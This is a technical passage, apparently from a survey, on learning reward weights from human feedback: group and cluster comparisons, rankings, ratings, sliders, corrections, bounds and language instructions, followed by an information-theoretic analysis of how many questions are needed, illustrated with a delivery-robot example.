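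The average also depends on how many copies of each behaviour the sampling happened to produce. Marks and colleagues avoided near-duplicates in their lighting gallery by repeatedly adding the image that differed most from its closest match among those already chosen. A reward-tuning display could do the same and show creeping, the steady pace and sprinting once each.

Each of these rules also needs a way to propose values that weren't in the batch. A weight of 0.5 falls in the gap between the two clusters, and a customer with that weight could easily have picked the fast cluster for its steady runs. If the next batch came only from the range 0.55 to 0.95, it would exclude this customer's true weight even though they made no mistake. Adding random variation to the surviving values would reduce this risk.

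### Groups that share one set of weights

Interactive Reward Tuning clusters similar runs from different weights, whereas Hwang and colleagues generate each group from a single set of weights. For each query, their system picks two sets of weights and generates several runs with each, and the person chooses the better group. They tested groups of two and five runs.

Seeing several runs makes a priority easier to recognise than seeing only one. In a single run, a household robot with a high weight on safety might drive down an empty corridor, where it behaves much like one with a high weight on speed. However, the person has no map of behaviours to explore, and the system still decides which runs they see.

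Updating is simple because the system knows which weights produced each group, so it can turn each answer into an inequality that the person's weights probably satisfy. If a delivery customer prefers a group of sprints, made with a = 0.8, to a group of creeping runs, made with a = 0.2, then the customer's own a is probably above 0.53, the value at which sprinting and creeping score the same. After all the queries, the system looks for the weights that best fit the answers while satisfying these inequalities.

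In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues analyse a version that is closer to choosing a cluster. The system marks out two regions of possible weights and generates a group of runs from weights throughout each region. The person compares the runs in matched pairs, one from each group. If they prefer one group's runs in a large enough majority of pairs, the system discards the other group's region. As with keeping only the fast cluster, a wrong answer can remove the true weights, but using a majority over several pairs makes a wrong answer less likely.

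### Ranking clusters to train a reward model

Group judgements can also train a reward model, which needs no list of features. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLRVis, a system in which people rank clusters of single moments rather than whole runs.

CLRVis places 2,000 states from runs of the current policy on a t-SNE map. Hovering over a point shows an image of the agent in that state. The person draws a loop around each group of states that seem about equally good, then types in the order of the groups from worst to best. The system turns this ranking into derived labels by pairing every state in a higher-ranked group with every state in a lower-ranked one. It trains the reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, trains the policy on the new reward model, and draws a new map.

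Ranking four clusters of 50 states each produces 15,000 derived labels, because there are six pairs of clusters and each contains 2,500 pairs of states. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of these comparisons will be similar and not very informative. They also tried asking people to give each cluster a numerical score, which people found difficult, and to compare two clusters, which worked less well than ranking.

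A state's position on the map depends on two learned descriptions. One comes from a network trained to give similar-looking images similar descriptions. The other comes from the reward model and places states with similar predicted rewards close together. As the reward model improves, good and bad states separate on the map and the clusters become easier to draw. The map is less reliable early on, when the reward model may be wrong and states that differ in value can appear side by side.

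Early maps also lacked variety. Training sometimes got stuck on poor policies, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the policy was producing too many similar states. They made each run switch to random actions at a randomly chosen moment to address this.

Judging still images is quick, but it only works when a single frame is enough to tell good behaviour from bad. A frame can show whether a simulated cheetah is standing on its head, but not whether it is halfway through a backflip or just falling over.

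### A tree of behaviours

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also train a reward model, but from groups of video clips. They arrange the clips in a tree using *agglomerative clustering*, which starts with each clip in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. The merges form the tree. For the delivery robot, if similarity were measured by speed, the steady runs would merge with the sprints before either joined the creeping runs.

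The display wraps this tree into a circle. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and segments further out are larger and larger clusters. Clicking an outer segment selects every behaviour in that cluster. A customer could select the whole fast cluster, or only the steady pace, one ring further in.

Two selected groups appear side by side as videos, and the person says which is closer to what they want. Before answering, they can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group. Coloured lines across the middle of the circle connect behaviours the person has already compared, and the colours show which one they preferred. The display hides the reward model's predictions so that these don't influence the person's judgement.

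Grey lines mark comparisons that the system suggests. To find them, it uses the disagreement among three reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did for single pairs. The score for two groups is

score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

where the size ratio is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the disagreement is 0.6 between two groups of equal size and 0.1 within them, the score is 6. If one group were three times as large as the other, it would fall to 2. The best suggestions are therefore pairs of evenly sized groups that differ in ways the models haven't settled, with little disagreement inside each group.

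People can ignore the suggestions, but Kompatscher and colleagues explain why variety in their comparisons matters if they do. Early in training, a robot learning to walk mostly falls over. If the person only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot will learn to stand still. It also has to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still.

With this interface, the researchers taught the simulated walker the splits in about 40 minutes, using 616 derived labels. They didn't write any reward terms, whereas Interactive Reward Tuning needed four for the same movement.

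### How many labels one answer is worth

CLRVis takes all m × n pairs from two groups of sizes m and n. Kompatscher and colleagues take only max(m, n) pairs, enough for every behaviour to appear at least once. When they used all the pairs, the resulting policies often got stuck at a mediocre level, which they attribute to the reward model overfitting to a poor reward.

The delivery robot shows how this could happen. A customer with a = 0.5 prefers the fast cluster because it contains the steady pace, their favourite. The six fast runs and four quiet runs make 24 pairs. Eight of the derived labels correctly rank the steady pace above creeping. The other 16 rank sprinting above creeping, but this customer slightly prefers creeping, by 0.60 to 0.55, so two thirds of the labels are wrong even though the customer answered sensibly.

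Taking max(m, n) gives six labels, of which four are still wrong. The proportion of errors is the same, but one judgement no longer counts 24 times in the training data. Editing the groups is a better remedy. If the customer first removes the sprints, two steady runs are compared with four creeping runs, and all four derived labels are correct. This takes more of the customer's time, and it only happens if they notice the group is mixed.

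### Trees compared with maps

A mixed group produces wrong labels, so a good display should put behaviours of similar value together. Kompatscher and colleagues compared their tree with t-SNE and with principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the data onto the two directions in which it varies most. All three methods used dynamic time warping to line up the recordings.

The researchers ran the comparison on ten cases in which they knew the true reward. A clustering algorithm grouped the points on the PCA and t-SNE maps, while the tree supplied its own clusters. They then measured how much the true reward varied within each cluster. It varied less within the tree's clusters than within those from PCA (p = 0.0001) and t-SNE (p = 0.0016). One likely reason is that flattening many dimensions into two discards information before the points are grouped, whereas the tree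 uses the original distances.

With the tree, the person also doesn't have to find clusters and draw around them, and can choose from both large and small groups. These advantages apply only to selecting groups. In the one case that Kompatscher and colleagues show in full, t-SNE kept similar behaviours together about as well as the tree. The ten-case test also used an algorithm to draw the clusters on the maps, and a person who can look at the behaviours might draw better ones. Marks and colleagues had tried both layouts in 1997, using a three-level hierarchy for lighting and a flat map for most other tasks. Both layouts sometimes put items in odd places, and some informal testers preferred the hierarchy while others preferred the map.

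The circular tree also has limits. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend sampling fewer than 200 behaviours per round. The tree shows how behaviours are related, but its segments are abstract shapes, and users have to click on them to see what the behaviours look like. One participant suggested showing a preview when the mouse hovers over a segment.

### Differences that the reward doesn't measure

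A related problem arises in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which trains policies for several competing goals. Its methods often produce a set of policies along the *Pareto front*, where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. The user then has to pick one, usually by looking at scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes *Q-steering*, an interactive method that can show the user what each basic policy achieves on each goal. The user sets target scores and can change them at any time, and the agent switches between policies to stay close to them.

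Policies with similar scores can behave very differently. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a small game in which a submarine collects treasure, with one score for the treasure's value and another for the time taken. Some policies go left and others go right, yet their scores are nearly equal. This difference would matter a great deal if one side of the map were hostile territory, but a person couldn't see it from the scores alone.

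To find such cases automatically, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy. A network compresses each run into three numbers, giving similar runs similar numbers, and the average over the runs describes the policy. The software then looks for pairs of policies with close scores but very different descriptions, and a person watches videos of both. In one such pair, found among 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot, one policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements and the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. For a simulated cheetah, the differences in the pairs they checked were hard to see. Mone and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Osika and others, which clusters policies using both their scores and video highlights of important moments. It only works when the software can read the agent's internal estimates of how good each action is.

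The same gap affects any system that learns a fixed list of weights. The map in Interactive Reward Tuning uses everything the agent observes, so left-going and right-going submarines could form separate clusters. A user might choose the left-going cluster because the right side is dangerous. But the reward has no weight for direction, so the system would attribute the choice to the wrong features, as with the customer who minded the blocked pavement. The display makes the missing feature easier to notice, but someone still has to add it to the reward. Shi and colleagues also list the restriction to linear rewards as a limitation of their system.

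### Similarity, visibility and skill

The value of a group judgement depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If distances are based on speed alone, the steady pace is grouped with sprinting. If the measure also included quietness, the steady pace would be 0.58 from creeping and 0.67 from sprinting, so it would join the quiet cluster. A customer with a = 0.6, whose favourite is the steady pace, would then rule it out by choosing the fast cluster.

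No measure is right for every purpose. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple decision problem in which any set of recorded runs has at least two valid clusterings. In a separate experiment, agents collected numbered balls, and the researchers wanted the runs grouped by ball number. Their neural network grouped them by the balls' positions instead, and recovered the intended grouping only when it started close to it.

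Marks and colleagues found that choosing what to measure was the hardest part of building a gallery, especially for animations. Poor measures filled the galleries with useless extremes, such as pendulums with tiny rods spinning at enormous speed. They recommend scaling the measurements to similar ranges, because otherwise the measurement with the largest numbers dominates, and taking logarithms of quantities such as speed, because people notice a small change in a slow movement more readily than the same change in a fast one.

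People also have to be able to see the behaviour. Video is a common way to present it, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and many simulated tasks come with pictures of every state. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some problems can't be shown visually. A policy for allocating donor hearts, for example, produces only tables of outcomes.

Reading the display takes skill as well. The user in the splits example had to know which chart showed the torso's height and what a narrow band meant. An engineer who works with the robot might already know this, but a customer waiting for a parcel would not. Shi and colleagues say that such users would need a tutorial and training, which could take longer than answering pairwise comparisons.

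## Other kinds of answer: rankings, ratings, limits, corrections and words

People can also show what they want by ranking several runs, moving a slider, pushing the robot, pressing its stop button or describing their wishes in words. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that one formula can turn many of these answers into evidence about reward weights.

### Every answer as a choice

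Jeon and colleagues treat each answer as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody showed the person a list. To use an answer, a designer has to specify two things. The *choice set*, C, contains everything the person could have done. The *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of choosing option c:

P(c | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c′)))

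The sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average score. In a pairwise comparison, C contains two runs and each run stands for itself, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula again.

A person with a stop button can press it or do nothing. The system treats pressing as a choice of the run so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing as a choice of the run the robot was about to complete. If a customer stops the delivery robot near a flight of steps, the system learns that standing still probably scores higher than carrying on.

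Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may get the choice set wrong when that set is not observed. If the customer had looked away and never considered the button, the formula would still count their silence as approval.

### Best of several, and rankings

When a person picks the best of k runs, C contains those k runs. This helps the customer with a speed weight of a = 0.5, who earlier had to choose between creeping and sprinting without seeing the steady pace. With all three on screen and β = 5, the customer picks the steady pace 48% of the time, creeping 29% and sprinting 23%.

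A longer list isn't always more informative, though. If a could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the three-way question yields 0.30 bits, while asking customers to choose between creeping and sprinting yields 0.42. Customers at 0.2 and 0.8 both find the steady pace acceptable and choose it about a third of the time, so that answer provides little information. With more reliable customers (β = 20), the three-way question yields more, 1.09 bits compared with 0.70.

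The formula also predicts poorly when some options are nearly identical. Adding a second, identical sprint raises the predicted chance that this customer picks a sprint from 23% to 37%, although their preferences haven't changed.

For rankings, the standard choice is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of best-of-k choices. The person picks the best run, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For three runs ranked A, B, C with scores S, the probability is

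P(A, B, C) = exp(βS_A) / [exp(βS_A) + exp(βS_B) + exp(βS_C)] × exp(βS_B) / [exp(βS_B) + exp(βS_C)]

With two runs, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out. If the person ranks only some of the runs, the system stops multiplying after the last place they filled in.

The lower places in a ranking can matter a great deal. The table shows the system's inferences when the three weights start out equally likely and β is 5.

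| Answer | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the steady pace as best | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Ranks steady, creep, sprint | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Ranking creeping above sprinting makes it very unlikely that the customer loves speed. However, the model assumes that people take as much care over the bottom of the list as the top. Someone who has found their favourite may order the rest carelessly, and the system will count those choices as much as the first.

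A single set of weights may also misrepresent rankings from several people. If half a household wants creeping and half wants sprinting, the weights may give the steady pace the highest reward, although it is nobody's favourite. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) describes *mixture models*, which assume that the answers come from several sources, each with its own preferences and an unknown share of the data.

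### Choosing a favourite and sorting the rest

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tried a format between picking and ranking. The person chooses a favourite and sorts everything else into groups from better to worse. If there are two groups, with n₁ items in the better one and n₂ in the worse one, this produces n₁ + n₁n₂ derived labels, because the favourite is preferred to everything in the better group, and everything in the better group is preferred to everything in the worse one. For example, ten runs split into a favourite, three good runs and six poor ones give 21 labels.

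Zintgraf and colleagues use only the nine pairs of adjacent runs from a full ranking of ten. Sorting therefore produces more labels from less information, and one carelessly placed run can make several of them wrong. A person who changes their mind in a later round also creates contradictory labels. Zintgraf and colleagues keep both because they found that removing contradictory labels made no significant difference.

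The 50 participants in an online study liked ranking most and sorting least, although the researchers had expected sorting to be the easiest and most popular format. After one minute, all the formats led to job offers of similar value, even though people answered about 15 pairwise questions in that time and only 8 to 10 in the other formats. The participants were following a written description of someone else's preferences, so the study didn't test how well people know their own.

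Two traffic experts in Amsterdam then used the tool to choose among 75 ways of running traffic signals, each with 11 measured outcomes. They answered 8 and 12 ranking questions before they were satisfied, compared with 22 and 20 pairwise ones. They chose the same setting when ranking but different settings when comparing pairs. Both preferred ranking because it made the options easier to compare, but a test with two people doesn't prove much.

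### Ratings and sliders

A rating is a number for a single run. The simplest way to use one is to train a reward model so that its predicted rewards over the run add up to the rating. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, which compares six types of feedback from simulated users. This method assumes that the rating accurately measures the run's total reward, but Zintgraf and colleagues object that numbers are an unnatural way to express preferences and that people's ratings change with their mood.

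Ratings also depend on what people expect. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. The paper's formalism therefore treats punishment as standing for the behaviour the person had expected. A customer whose weights haven't changed might give the steady pace 8 out of 10 in the first week and 5 a month later, after seeing the robot do better.

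A slider avoids some of this by asking how much better one run is than another. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people place it anywhere from −1, a strong preference for one run, to 1, a strong preference for the other. Without noise, the position is

position = (difference in score) / (α × largest possible difference in score)

and anything beyond −1 or 1 stops at the end of the slider. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily a person goes to the extremes, and the system has to infer it along with the weights. The full model adds random error and rounds to the nearest step. With a step size of 1, the slider becomes three buttons, including "About Equal".

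If people answered perfectly, a slider answer would give much more information about the weights than a choice. Choosing A shows only which side of a plane the weights lie on, while a position partway along the slider gives the exact size of the preference relative to that person's largest possible preference.

Suppose customers compare the steady pace with creeping and α is 1. For a customer with a = 0.5, the scores differ by 0.10 and the largest difference between any two runs is 0.15, so the slider belongs at 0.67. For a customer with a = 0.8, the two differences are 0.34 and 0.46, so it belongs at 0.74. On a slider with steps of 0.1, both customers answer 0.7, even though the second customer's difference in score is more than three times the first's. A question about a different pair of runs would distinguish them.

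Wilde and colleagues ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot arm served a drink. After ten questions, weights learned from the slider predicted people's later slider answers better than weights learned from the three buttons. But participants found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive, and there was no clear difference in how well they liked the resulting behaviour. Their answers were also noisy. Based on pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of the slider error to 0.35, compared with 0.1 in simulation, and they acknowledge that their model of the user may be inaccurate. Zintgraf and colleagues had rejected strength-of-preference answers for a similar reason. They regard preferences as essentially an ordering and thought the risk of misreading the distances between options was too high.

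### Asking which feature mattered

To find out the reason behind a choice, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible. They model the answer as another noisy choice:

P(feature f) ∝ exp(β_f × w_f × |difference in feature f|)

A feature is a likely answer if it has a large weight and the two runs differ a lot on it. This answer has its own reliability, β_f, separate from the comparison's.

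Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known, which can count the same evidence twice. In the pairwise example, run A is faster and run B is quieter. Choosing A raised the probability of a = 0.8 from 0.33 to 0.61. If the customer then names speed as the reason, the formula raises it again to 0.78. But speed was the only feature in A's favour, so anyone who preferred A would have given that reason. Asking for the reason adds information only when several features could explain the choice, for example if A is both faster and keeps further from pedestrians.

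The extra question did help when there were seven driving features. Ten students answered 20 questions of each type, then compared the resulting driving styles without knowing their own true weights. They preferred the style learned with feature questions 74% of the time. In an earlier pilot, people also answered the comparisons more reliably when a feature question followed. In that condition, the software chose runs that differed on only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare.

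Basu and colleagues let participants answer "I don't know". In simulation, this option improved the learned weights, but results became much worse when the algorithm tried to predict who would use it and planned its questions accordingly. They suspect the cause was their rule for selecting questions, volume removal, which can favour a comparison between identical runs.

Feature questions also require a list of features that people understand. If blocking the pavement isn't on the list, the customer has to skip the question or name something else. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) replaces the list with a short written reason for each preference, so the customer can at least mention the blocked pavement. A language model then converts each reason into a list of numbers for training.

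### Pushing the robot

People near a robot can correct it with a push. Jeon and colleagues define the choice set as every push the person could have made. Each push represents a new path, made by smoothly bending the robot's planned path through the position it was pushed to while keeping the start and end fixed. A simpler method treats the corrected path as preferred to the original in a pairwise comparison.

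The basic update changes each weight according to how much the push changed that feature. But a push can also change features the person didn't mean to change. A customer who steers the delivery robot away from a flower bed also slows it down, and the update may lower the weight on speed as if the customer disliked it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) assumes that people try to change only one feature at a time. The robot estimates which feature the push was most likely meant to change and updates only that weight. This filters out many accidental changes, but it also discards part of any push meant to change two features.

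A single push may also be part of a longer plan. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, point out that earlier methods either learned from each push separately or waited until the task was over. Their method learns from all the pushes so far and allows for people giving up some immediate improvement for a better result later. In remote and in-person experiments, people conveyed their goals best when the robot took the sequence into account.

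### Written weights as evidence

Designers make choices too when they write reward weights by hand. *Inverse reward design*, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built on this idea, assumes that designers tend to write weights that work well in the settings they have in mind:

P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ̃)

Φ̃ is the average of the robot's feature totals in those settings when it follows the written weights. Under one of their approximations, the robot treats the written weights as if the designer had given it β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour.

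Suppose an engineer writes a = 0.5 for the delivery robot, tests it and sees it keep the steady pace. Any value from 0.375 to about 0.67 would have produced the same test result, so the system can't tell which of them the engineer wanted. The robot then reaches a smoother street, where it can travel at full speed with a quietness of 0.45. At a = 0.5, the fast run scores 0.725 and beats the steady pace, which scores 0.70. At a = 0.375, the fast run scores only 0.66. A robot that takes the written number literally speeds up, while one that plans for the worst plausible weights keeps to the steady pace.

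Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The designer had considered only grass, dirt and the target, but the robot then encountered lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the planner treated lava as possibly terrible and avoided it. But it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. The researchers chose the written weights themselves or drew them at random, so the experiment didn't test the mistakes that real designers make.

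Designers can provide more evidence by writing a separate set of weights for each setting. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these sets as independent observations of one true reward, so the designer doesn't have to find one set that works everywhere. But a designer who underrates safety will probably do so in every setting, and treating those errors as independent would make the system more confident in them.

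### Moving a target or a limit

Some people naturally think in terms of limits. A clinician planning internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer might want the dose to cover at least 95% of the tumour but accept no less than 90%. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, call the desired target a *soft bound* and the strict limit a *hard bound*. Their system, Active-MoSH, learns from how people adjust these bounds.

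For each goal, utility is 0 at the hard bound and 1 at the soft bound. Beyond the soft bound, it rises a quarter as fast and eventually levels off. Any result that falls short of the hard bound has a utility of minus infinity. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues combine the goals with a formula that depends mainly on the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. Unlike a weighted sum, this formula can select a middling compromise, such as the delivery run with 0.5 for speed and 0.6 for quietness.

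A session proceeds as follows:

1. The person sets a first soft and hard bound for each goal.
2. The system shows a small, varied set of options, none of which is worse than another on every goal.
3. The person moves one bound.
4. The system ranks the options on screen by how close they are to the bound's new position, and uses this ranking to update the weights with the Plackett–Luce model.
5. It also updates its estimate of the bound itself, treating the number the person entered as a noisy reading of the bound they really want.
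6. It selects new options that should suit the likely weights and bounds, and the person continues from step 3.

A separate part, C-MoSH, looks for good options the person may have excluded by accident. It relaxes one hard bound slightly and searches for an option that is likely to do better on another goal than the best one found so far. If the clinician's limit on the bladder dose rules out a plan with much better tumour coverage, C-MoSH can show the clinician that plan. If the search finds no likely improvement, the clinician has some reassurance that the limit isn't ruling out a much better plan.

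The fourth step is the weakest, because the person never gave a ranking. Chen and colleagues justify it with research showing that people judge options relative to a reference point, which a new target can shift. For soft bounds, the option closest to the new target ranks highest. Suppose a delivery customer raises the target for quietness from 0.3 to 0.5. The steady pace has a quietness of 0.7, sprinting 0.1 and creeping 1.0, so the system ranks them steady, sprint, creep. This ranking implies that a customer who has just asked for less noise prefers the noisiest run to the quietest. If the linear reward with β = 5 stood in for Active-MoSH's own utility, the probability of a = 0.8 would rise from 33% to 57%, when it should fall.

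The ranking also conflicts with the system's own utility function, in which exceeding a target never makes an option worse. Other moves are ambiguous too. When a person relaxes a hard limit, Chen and colleagues interpret this as interest in the newly allowed options, but a clinician may lower the minimum coverage reluctantly and still want as much coverage as possible. A limit may also come from a regulation, in which case it gives no information about the person's own trade-offs. If the person changes nothing, the system treats its current bounds as more certain, although the person may just be tired.

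Researchers could easily test the interpretation by asking people to rank the visible options after they move a bound. Chen and colleagues instead evaluated the whole system, and participants reached better options by their second answer than with pairwise comparison. This result doesn't show that the inferred ranking is right, because the bounds narrow the search directly even if the ranking is wrong.

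### From words to weights

Answering in words is easiest for people, but their words are among the hardest answers to interpret. In Jeon and colleagues' formalism, the choice set contains every instruction the person might have given, and each instruction stands for all the behaviours consistent with it. "Don't wake the baby" is consistent with the delivery robot never leaving the depot. But a customer who wanted that would have said "stay there", so the system can use what linguists call pragmatic reasoning to infer that they still want their parcel.

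A language model can turn words into weights without an explicit list of alternatives. For *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the household robot's task, definitions of five objectives and a user's instruction, and asked it for the weights. They compared the results with experts' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. The best of four prompts, which asked the model to reason step by step, gave a similarity of 0.61. Adding six worked examples to that prompt lowered the similarity to 0.48. Weights inferred from 25 choices between groups of two runs had a similarity of 0.94.

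Even a score of 0.61 may be little better than ignoring the instructions and weighting all five objectives equally. Equal weights would score at least 0.45 against any expert's answer, and 0.63 if the expert had divided the weight evenly between two objectives. The instructions came from scenarios that prioritised one or two objectives.

People's judgements of the resulting behaviour were more favourable. They preferred the run made for a given scenario over runs made for other scenarios 60% of the time with language and 65% with group comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. One sentence therefore did nearly as well as 25 group choices. These results are from a 2023 model, and a current one would probably do better. But no model can work out from "be quick but careful" exactly how much noise a saved minute is worth.

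Newer systems supplement the user's words with other information. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a user might ask a racing agent to drive as fast as possible without leaving the track. A language model proposes weights and revises them over five rounds of training, using statistics on how the agent drove. The statistics can show that the car left the track too often, but not whether the user would accept leaving it once more for a faster lap.

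*Masked IRL* (2025) combines instructions with demonstrations, on the grounds that language alone is too ambiguous to capture exactly what people want. The demonstration shows what the words refer to, and the words help to show which parts of the demonstration matter, as when a customer says "keep away from that" while steering the robot around a puddle.

Language models can also write the reward function. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a programmer supplies the reward for the task, and a model writes code for an additional reward based on the user's preferences. The code can refer to both the previous and next subtasks, so it can represent a preference about their order, which a weight on speed or noise cannot.

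This freedom allows more mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used a language model to write a reward for a simulated walker. The reward correctly included forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but combined them so that walking faster than 1 metre per second lost reward. Overall, it discouraged the robot from walking at all. The researchers wanted to start from this function and learn a correction from preferences, but the correction would first have had to cancel the incentive not to walk.

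### What each answer assumes about the person

The formulas look alike, but they depend on quite different assumptions about people.

| Answer | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|
| Best of several | They considered every run, and near-copies count as separate options |
| Ranking | They chose from the top down, with equal care throughout |
| Favourite and groups | They prefer every run in a better group to every run in a worse one |
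| Rating | They use the scale in the same way each time |
| Slider | They judge each difference against the largest one possible |
| Feature question | They know why they chose, and the reason is on the list |
| Correction | They meant the change that the system attributes to the push |
| Written weights | They had particular settings in mind, and the weights work well there |
| Moved target or limit | They prefer options close to its new position |
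| Instruction | They mean what the language model takes them to mean |

Pairwise choices require fewer assumptions than most of these kinds of answer, which is a reason to keep using them even when another kind could convey more information. If a slider position is wrong by 0.3, a system that treats the position as exact will rule out the right weights, while a system that uses only the direction of the preference may be unaffected.

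Jeon and colleagues suggest combining different types of answer by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type. A robot could then learn from a demonstration, a few comparisons and an occasional press of the stop button. In their tests, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for later adjustments. They also point out that a person's choice of how to respond is informative, since somebody who presses the stop button has decided that a gentle push isn't enough.

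The values of β are important when answers are combined, because a few slider answers can outweigh many sound comparisons if the system overestimates how reliably people use the slider. A customer who has misunderstood what the robot is doing may make the same mistake in every kind of answer, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't allow for this.

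## What theory says about the number of questions needed

The number of possible answers to a question limits how much a system can learn from one reply. If n answers are possible, a reply carries at most log₂ n bits. A choice between two runs therefore carries at most 1 bit, and picking the best of four carries at most 2. A ranking of four runs has 24 possible results, so it carries at most about 4.6 bits. Adding an "About Equal" button to a pairwise comparison raises its limit from 1 bit to about 1.58.

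The same arithmetic gives a minimum number of questions. Finding one behaviour among 200 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so someone may need to answer eight pairwise comparisons. Eight is enough only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half and every answer is correct. An even split yields one bit, but most questions yield much less. The best first question for the delivery robot yielded 0.42 bits.

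### The cost of errors

If a person answers wrongly with probability p, whatever the question, the limit for a two-way choice falls to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Error rate | Most bits per answer | Questions to find one behaviour in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 10.7 |
| 12.8% | 0.45 | 17.1 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 40.5 |

An error rate of 12.8%, or about one answer in eight, removes more than half the information because there is no way to tell which answers are wrong. Repeating questions to correct these errors is inefficient. Asking a question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 4.5%, but the three answers together yield at most 0.74 bits, while two answers to different questions could yield 0.90 bits.

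The formula treats close pairs and easy ones alike.

### Many labels from one answer

A choice between two given groups of eight behaviours can produce 64 labels, one for every pair across the groups. But the choice has only two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. Because all 64 labels come from the same choice, a mistaken click affects all of them.

A system that treats the labels from one answer as independent becomes far too confident. Suppose it is estimating which of two driving styles a person prefers, and people answer such questions correctly 87.2% of the time. One answer favours the chosen style by 6.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds 64 times, once for each label, gives about 10⁵³ to 1. Kompatscher and colleagues' rule would keep only eight labels, but treating those as independent would still give more than 4 million to 1. Counting each of the 64 labels as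 1/64 of an answer would restore the original odds of 6.8 to 1.

Any real advantage over a pairwise comparison has to come from elsewhere. The answer to a question about two contrasting groups may be harder to predict, and so more informative. If the system is already 90% sure which of two runs a person will choose, even an error-free answer yields only 0.47 bits on average. Seeing several runs might also prevent mistakes, but if people make errors on 12.8% of single pairs, eliminating all of them would raise the limit only from 0.45 bits to 1, a factor of 2.2.

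The person's choice of what to compare could add much more information. Someone who can select any subset of 200 behaviours on a map has 2²⁰⁰ possible selections, so each selection can provide at most 200 bits. The real figure is far lower, because people tend to select neighbouring points together and the system needs a model of why people select what they do in order to learn from their selections. If the system learns only from which of two groups the person prefers, letting them choose the groups helps only by producing a better question.

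### How top-down search can lose the best behaviour

With clusters, a person could narrow 200 behaviours to one in eight choices by keeping the better half each time. However, this search can lose the best behaviour even if the person never makes a mistake.

Suppose one cluster contains behaviours with utilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.20, and another contains three behaviours worth 0.50 each. A person who judges clusters by their average chooses the second, because its average is 0.50 and the first's is 0.45. The search then discards the behaviour worth 0.95. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the search never returns to a discarded cluster.

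The search is safe if people see each cluster's best member, judge the cluster by it, and answer without error. If the display shows three randomly chosen videos from a cluster of 50, the best behaviour has only a 6% chance of being among them.

Comparing clusters by their average utility can also be safe if the utilities within each cluster are similar enough. When they differ by at most δ, a cluster's best member is at most δ above its average. Discarding the cluster with the lower average then loses at most δ of utility, and loses nothing if the two averages are at least δ apart. These losses can add up over several levels. The early choices are usually the riskiest, because utilities tend to vary most in large clusters.

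Errors make the search even less reliable. At an error rate of 12.8%, the chance of eight correct choices in a row is 33%. A distribution over weights is less affected by such errors.

The sieving rule that Zilberstein and colleagues use is safer, because it keeps any option that could still beat the current favourite. Suppose a delivery customer's answers show that a is above 0.54. The system can drop the creeping option, because the steady pace beats it at every remaining value of a, but it must keep the sprinting option, which is best when a is above about 0.67. The rule requires linear utility and correct earlier answers, but it doesn't depend on how anyone judges a cluster.

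### How the number grows with features and accuracy

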